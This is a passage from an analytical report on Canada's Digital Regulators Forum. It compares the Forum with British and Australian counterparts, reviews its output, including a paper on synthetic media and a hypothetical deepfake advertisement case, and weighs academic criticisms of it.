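"Modelled on the DRCF" is a fair description of the Forum's legal form but too strong for the Forum as a whole. "Partly inspired by the DRCF" is safer, and it allows for Australian influence as well.

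### Australia's forum

Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum, or DP-REG, brings together the country's competition and consumer regulator, its communications regulator, its privacy office and the eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online harms. Like the Canadian Forum but unlike the DRCF, it has no financial regulator. Canada had no online safety regulator that could have been a fourth member. DP-REG also has its own website, which the Canadian Forum lacks.

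DP-REG has also set itself modest public targets, and outsiders can check whether it meets them. Its priorities for 2026–28 include better systems for sharing information and working together on regulatory reform. It promised to hold an event with civil society groups and survey the attendees, train its members' staff, and publish a paper on dispute resolution.

Another target was a memorandum of understanding between the four members by 30 June 2026. They signed it on 17 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding* (2026). It came three years after the Canadian forum's own founding document, too late for Canada's founders to copy, but the four Canadian members could consider something similar now. A memorandum could settle in advance how they use their existing powers to share information, though it would not override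 the confidentiality rules in their statutes.

### The international network

The British, Australian and Canadian forums also meet through the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation (INDRC). The DRCF leads the network, which it launched in June 2023, the same month that the Canadian Forum began. The Canadian regulators had begun exploratory talks by March, so the idea for their forum did not come from the INDRC.

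As of October 2024, Patterson listed five members: the British, Irish, Australian, Dutch and Canadian forums. The Canadian Forum said it had joined to strengthen its international ties, given "the scale and global nature of digital markets". The members compare how each country coordinates its own digital regulation, and have discussed AI, digital skills and emerging technologies.

On 8 November 2024 the network and the OECD held a workshop in Paris on how different digital rules interact and how regulators can organise their cooperation. More than 300 people attended, according to the DRCF. Cramer found that the listed speakers included regulators, academics, lawyers and some companies, and called the workshop the network's clearest output so far.

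In a joint statement afterwards, the members resolved to keep sharing knowledge and discussing practical cooperation, both on issues that cut across their mandates and on new regulatory concerns. The DRCF's summary of the statement doesn't mention joint investigations or common rules.

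## What the Forum has produced, and how it has been judged

The Forum spent its first year teaching its own members' staff about AI. It published its first substantial paper in September 2025 and invited outsiders to a workshop in May 2026.

### A first year of learning

Rebecca Ianno of the Competition Bureau told a Toronto privacy conference that the founders' priorities for the first year were closer relations between the three agencies and a shared understanding of AI, according to IAPP's *Staff of Canada's Digital Regulators Forum share insights from year one* (2024). Grace Angkasa, an analyst at the CRTC, said the work on AI aimed to agree on a definition, make staff aware of the complications AI could cause them, and brainstorm principles for regulating it.

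The main activity was an eight-part speaker series for employees of all three agencies, with talks by academics, industry experts and the agencies' own specialists. The members counted this series and joining the INDRC among their main accomplishments in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum marks successful first year* (2024). They also took part in an online series on digital competition run by Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies. Matthew Boswell, who had chaired the Forum that year, handed the role to Philippe Dufresne in May 2024.

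None of this gave companies or the public anything they could use directly, and outsiders cannot tell how much the staff learned. It was still a sensible way to begin. Angkasa said that the extent of generative AI's effect on the agencies' sectors remained unclear, and that major companies were pushing many of the voluntary AI standards. Regulators who did not understand the technology would have had to rely on those companies to explain it.

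The Forum gave much less attention to data portability, the other topic in its founding announcement, and has not published a paper on it. The Competition Bureau studied the topic alone and found that people were more likely to move their data between companies if they expected to save time or money, knew they could and trusted the process.

### What the members planned and what they delivered

| Year | Plan | Result |
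|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Closer relations and a shared understanding of AI | Speaker series, INDRC membership and joint learning events |
| 2024–25 | A joint policy recommendation on one AI topic, and a second line of work on other shared issues | Paper on synthetic media and talks at conferences |
| 2025–26 | A workshop for stakeholders and a series of articles | Workshop on AI, an article on digital design and a publication on AI principles |

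The Forum's output fell furthest short of its plans in the second year. David Stenton, an analyst at the OPC, told the Toronto conference that the top priority was to choose an AI topic and issue a joint policy recommendation on it. The members chose synthetic media, but they described the resulting paper as an overview of regulation and "key considerations", which is less than a recommendation. The paper came out several months after the year ended.

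Stenton said the second line of work might be a mapping exercise to show trends and what each agency was doing. The Forum's publications include no such map, though one would have helped companies work out which agency to approach.

In the third year the members did what they had said they would, although two publications make a rather short series.

### The paper on synthetic media

The four agency heads discussed AI at the Bureau's Competition Summit in September 2024, a year before the paper appeared. They called a coordinated effort "essential", according to The Wire Report's *Coordinated effort is 'essential' in tackling AI policy issues* (2024). But Patterson recorded that each had a different problem in mind. Dufresne was investigating whether people had consented to the use of their personal information in an AI technology. Vicky Eatrides expected the CRTC to consider AI-generated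 material when it redefined Canadian content. Drew Olsen thought the Copyright Board would have to decide how to value works made with AI. Boswell pointed to a Bureau consultation on how AI might harm competition.

The members divided their paper, *Synthetic media in the digital landscape*, in much the same way. They summarized it in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum publishes paper on synthetic media* (2025):

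- The CRTC wrote about creators. Synthetic media gives them new tools for making video and audio, and may reduce their costs and make their work more accessible. The CRTC wants them to be open about using it.
- The Competition Bureau wrote about deception. Advertisers who use deepfakes to mislead people may violate the Competition Act and CASL. Labels might help people recognize synthetic content, and the Bureau set out three considerations for designing them.
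- The Copyright Board wrote about who counts as the author of AI-generated work and how to pay creators fairly. It also reviewed how governments in Canada and abroad are responding.
- The OPC wrote about the personal information that goes into synthetic media, such as the images someone needs to copy a face accurately. It affirmed that PIPEDA applies to any such use. It also examined whether the finished product may itself be personal information.

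*Federal regulators warn of privacy, copyright risks from AI-generated media* (Singh, 2025) presented the paper mainly as a warning. That fairly describes three of the four contributions, but the CRTC also saw benefits for Canadian producers.

The members also reviewed foreign rules, including the European Union's AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum released paper on synthetic media in digital landscape* (2025). The Canadian measures they discussed included a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI and an AI strategy for the federal public service. Neither would stop a dishonest advertiser, so for now the agencies must rely on their older laws.

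### Who could act on a deepfake advertisement

Suppose a company advertises a skin cream with a fake video of a famous Canadian singer praising it while one of her songs plays in the background. She has never used the cream and did not agree to any of this.

The Competition Bureau has the strongest case because the company is misleading customers about an endorsement. The Bureau can investigate that as deceptive marketing, whether the company used AI or hired a lookalike. Penalties can be large. The Competition Tribunal ordered the cinema chain Cineplex to pay nearly C$39 million over how it presented its online booking fee.

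The paper is clear that the OPC could investigate how the company obtained and used the singer's face and voice, since the OPC holds that PIPEDA covers any use of personal information to make synthetic media. But the OPC could only recommend that the company stop.

The Copyright Board could do the least. It sets prices for using works and does not police infringement, so whoever owns the song would have to sue. Copyright would not protect the singer's face or voice. Denmark has moved to extend its copyright law to people's likenesses, and Miller Thomson, a Canadian law firm, wrote that doing the same in Canada would be a significant shift. The firm noted that the singer might already be able to sue the company for exploiting her likeness for profit.

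The CRTC's role depends on how the advertisement reaches people. If it ran on television, the broadcasting rules could apply. If the company emailed it to people without their consent, the CRTC could act under CASL, and the Bureau could use the same law against the misleading claims.

The agencies could also share evidence about a video sent by email, under the exception for spam, but that exception probably would not cover the same video in a social media feed. Dufresne told a parliamentary committee about the limits on joint investigations in answer to a question about deepfakes (openparliament.ca transcript).

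The paper leaves several parts of this example unsettled, including whether the finished video counts as the singer's personal information. If it does, other companies that spread it may also have duties under PIPEDA, even if they had no part in making it. The OPC examined that question but reached a firm conclusion only about the information used to make the video.

Labelling is another option. A dishonest advertiser has no reason to label its own fake, so a platform would probably have to do it, and people might not notice the label. *Human or AI*, a paper from the Canadian policy institute The Dais, tested different labels on a mock Facebook feed and found that small ones made no meaningful difference.

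The members' summary also does not identify which agency would take the lead. The Forum cannot act on a complaint, and the singer would probably have to complain to the Bureau and the OPC separately. The Competition Bureau's *Watch out for AI-generated government impersonators* (2026), which warns about a related kind of fake, tells people to contact the Bureau or the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre.

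### How the British forum studied the same subject

The DRCF had published its own paper, *The Future of Synthetic Media* (2024), ten months earlier. To prepare it, DRCF staff did desk research, interviewed people from government, industry, universities and civil society, and held workshops with experts from the four member regulators. They used the results to write three scenarios for the next three to five years. They stated that the paper summarized stakeholders' views and was not a policy position.

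The Canadian members organized their paper around their own mandates, which is more direct for a reader who wants to know what the law requires. The British method is better at finding problems that regulators may not have thought of. Several DRCF interviewees worried less about sophisticated deepfakes than about "cheapfakes", crude fakes that anyone can make and spread in large numbers. If they are right, investigating advertisements one at a time will not achieve much.

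In one of the scenarios, technology companies label synthetic content reliably and people become better at spotting it. But many people then assume that anything without a label is genuine, which leaves them more exposed to old-fashioned scams. The scenario is imagined, so it isn't evidence, but it is a good reason not to treat labels as a complete solution.

The DRCF disclaimed any policy position, but its paper contains a firmer view of platforms' duties than the Canadian members' summary does. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, considers that a platform must take appropriate steps to prevent and remove misleading content that others post, or risk breaking consumer law. This would matter to the singer because the platform may be much easier to find than the company selling the cream.

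Neither forum committed its members to much afterwards. The DRCF's members promised to follow the technology, keep talking to stakeholders and look for further chances to work together.

### The publications and workshop of 2026

*Digital Design to Support Informed Consumer Choices* is about how the design of websites and apps affects people's decisions. The OPC and the Competition Bureau, two of the Forum's four members, wrote it, according to *Designing for Privacy*, a presentation on complying with PIPEDA.

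Those two agencies have reason to work on this together, because a single website can use deceptive design in ways that raise both competition and privacy problems. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has given examples of each. A shop that reveals mandatory fees only at the end of a purchase raises a competition problem, while an app whose default settings expose personal information raises a privacy one. The Bureau is also developing tools to help its staff deal with harmful design.

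The Bureau told the OECD in May 2026 that the Forum's members publish papers like this one to raise public awareness, which suggests it is more an educational article than a joint statement of what the law requires. The British equivalent went further: in it, the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator set out their shared concerns, gave examples of harmful design and explained that such design could infringe data protection law as well as hurt consumers and competition. DataGuidance, a privacy research service, called the British paper one of the DRCF's first joint position papers.

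The other publication is *Canadian Regulatory Perspectives on Principles Informing the Development and Use of AI*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists it among the Forum's 2026 publications, above the workshop announcement of 11 May. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, so the paper probably came out after that date. Its subject goes back to the Forum's first year, when the members set out to brainstorm principles for regulating AI. The members may have presented their views side by side, as they had on synthetic media, but the only evidence for this is the word "perspectives" in the title.

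The workshop was a three-and-a-half-hour online event on 21 May 2026. In the CRTC's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum hosting interactive workshop* (2026), the members invited stakeholders to discuss how AI was affecting their fields, what might change over the next five years and where they could collaborate. All four agency heads were due to speak on a panel. According to Lexpert's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum workshop will feature regulatory perspectives on AI*, the programme also included Scott Hutton of the CRTC and Claire Woodside of Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre.

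This brought the Forum closer to the DRCF's practice of consulting outsiders. The members promised to publish recordings and a report, which matter because places were limited.

### Cramer's criticisms

Patterson asked in October 2024 whether the Forum's members would influence each other's enforcement, and concluded that they might or might not. Cramer examined the question more fully in a 2025 essay, which the CRTC published on its website. The essay compares public information about five national forums with academic theories of regulation and governance, so it would not cover anything the agencies did in private.

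Cramer found that none of the five forums had yet produced joint regulation. This is true of the Canadian forum, but that forum has no power to make rules, so the finding is not much of a criticism.

It is fairer to judge the Forum by whether it has helped its members enforce existing laws, and there is no public sign that it has. The members did not credit it with any enforcement action when they announced the results of its first two years. In its 2026 note to the OECD, the Bureau listed the Forum as a way to share information and learn about the other agencies' roles, but the enforcement cases in the note were the Bureau's own. Informal conversations may still have changed how an investigator approached a case, and the members might not have announced it.

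The OPC and the Bureau had a common interest in deceptive design, but the organized enforcement work went through existing international networks and did not need the Forum. In 2024 the OPC and 24 other privacy authorities checked websites and apps for designs that undermine privacy. They coordinated with an international network of consumer protection authorities that includes the Bureau, according to Fasken's *Discover the OPC's Findings on Deceptive Design Patterns* (2024).

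Cramer also thought the forums paid too much attention to AI and would do better to study the online platforms they already regulate and how those companies make money. Drawing on the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, Cramer argued that AI consists of many parts that existing regulators can handle under existing laws.

The Canadian members chose AI because it was changing quickly and affected all of them. Their paper on synthetic media is closer to Mueller's advice than Cramer's criticism implies, since each agency applied its existing mandate to the technology. But Cramer has a point about what the Forum neglected. It left data portability to the Bureau, even though portability directly affects how platforms keep their customers. The digital design article is a step toward what Cramer recommended.

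Less convincingly, Cramer argued that the Forum needs a memorandum of understanding because terms of reference do not give it the "teeth" for coordinated regulation. The only memorandum Cramer found was the three founders' agreement on spam. The Copyright Board is not part of that agreement and does not need to be, because it does not enforce the anti-spam law. A new memorandum could still serve a more modest purpose, such as settling which regulator responds first to a deepfake advertisement.

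Cramer's complaint about scattered information is better founded. Cramer recommended that every forum have its own website, but Canada's does not have one. The Competition Bureau and the OPC do each keep a page that lists the Forum's publications, and readers can reach most of its work from either page. In August 2026, however, the OPC's page listed neither the promised workshop report nor a review of the Forum's third year.
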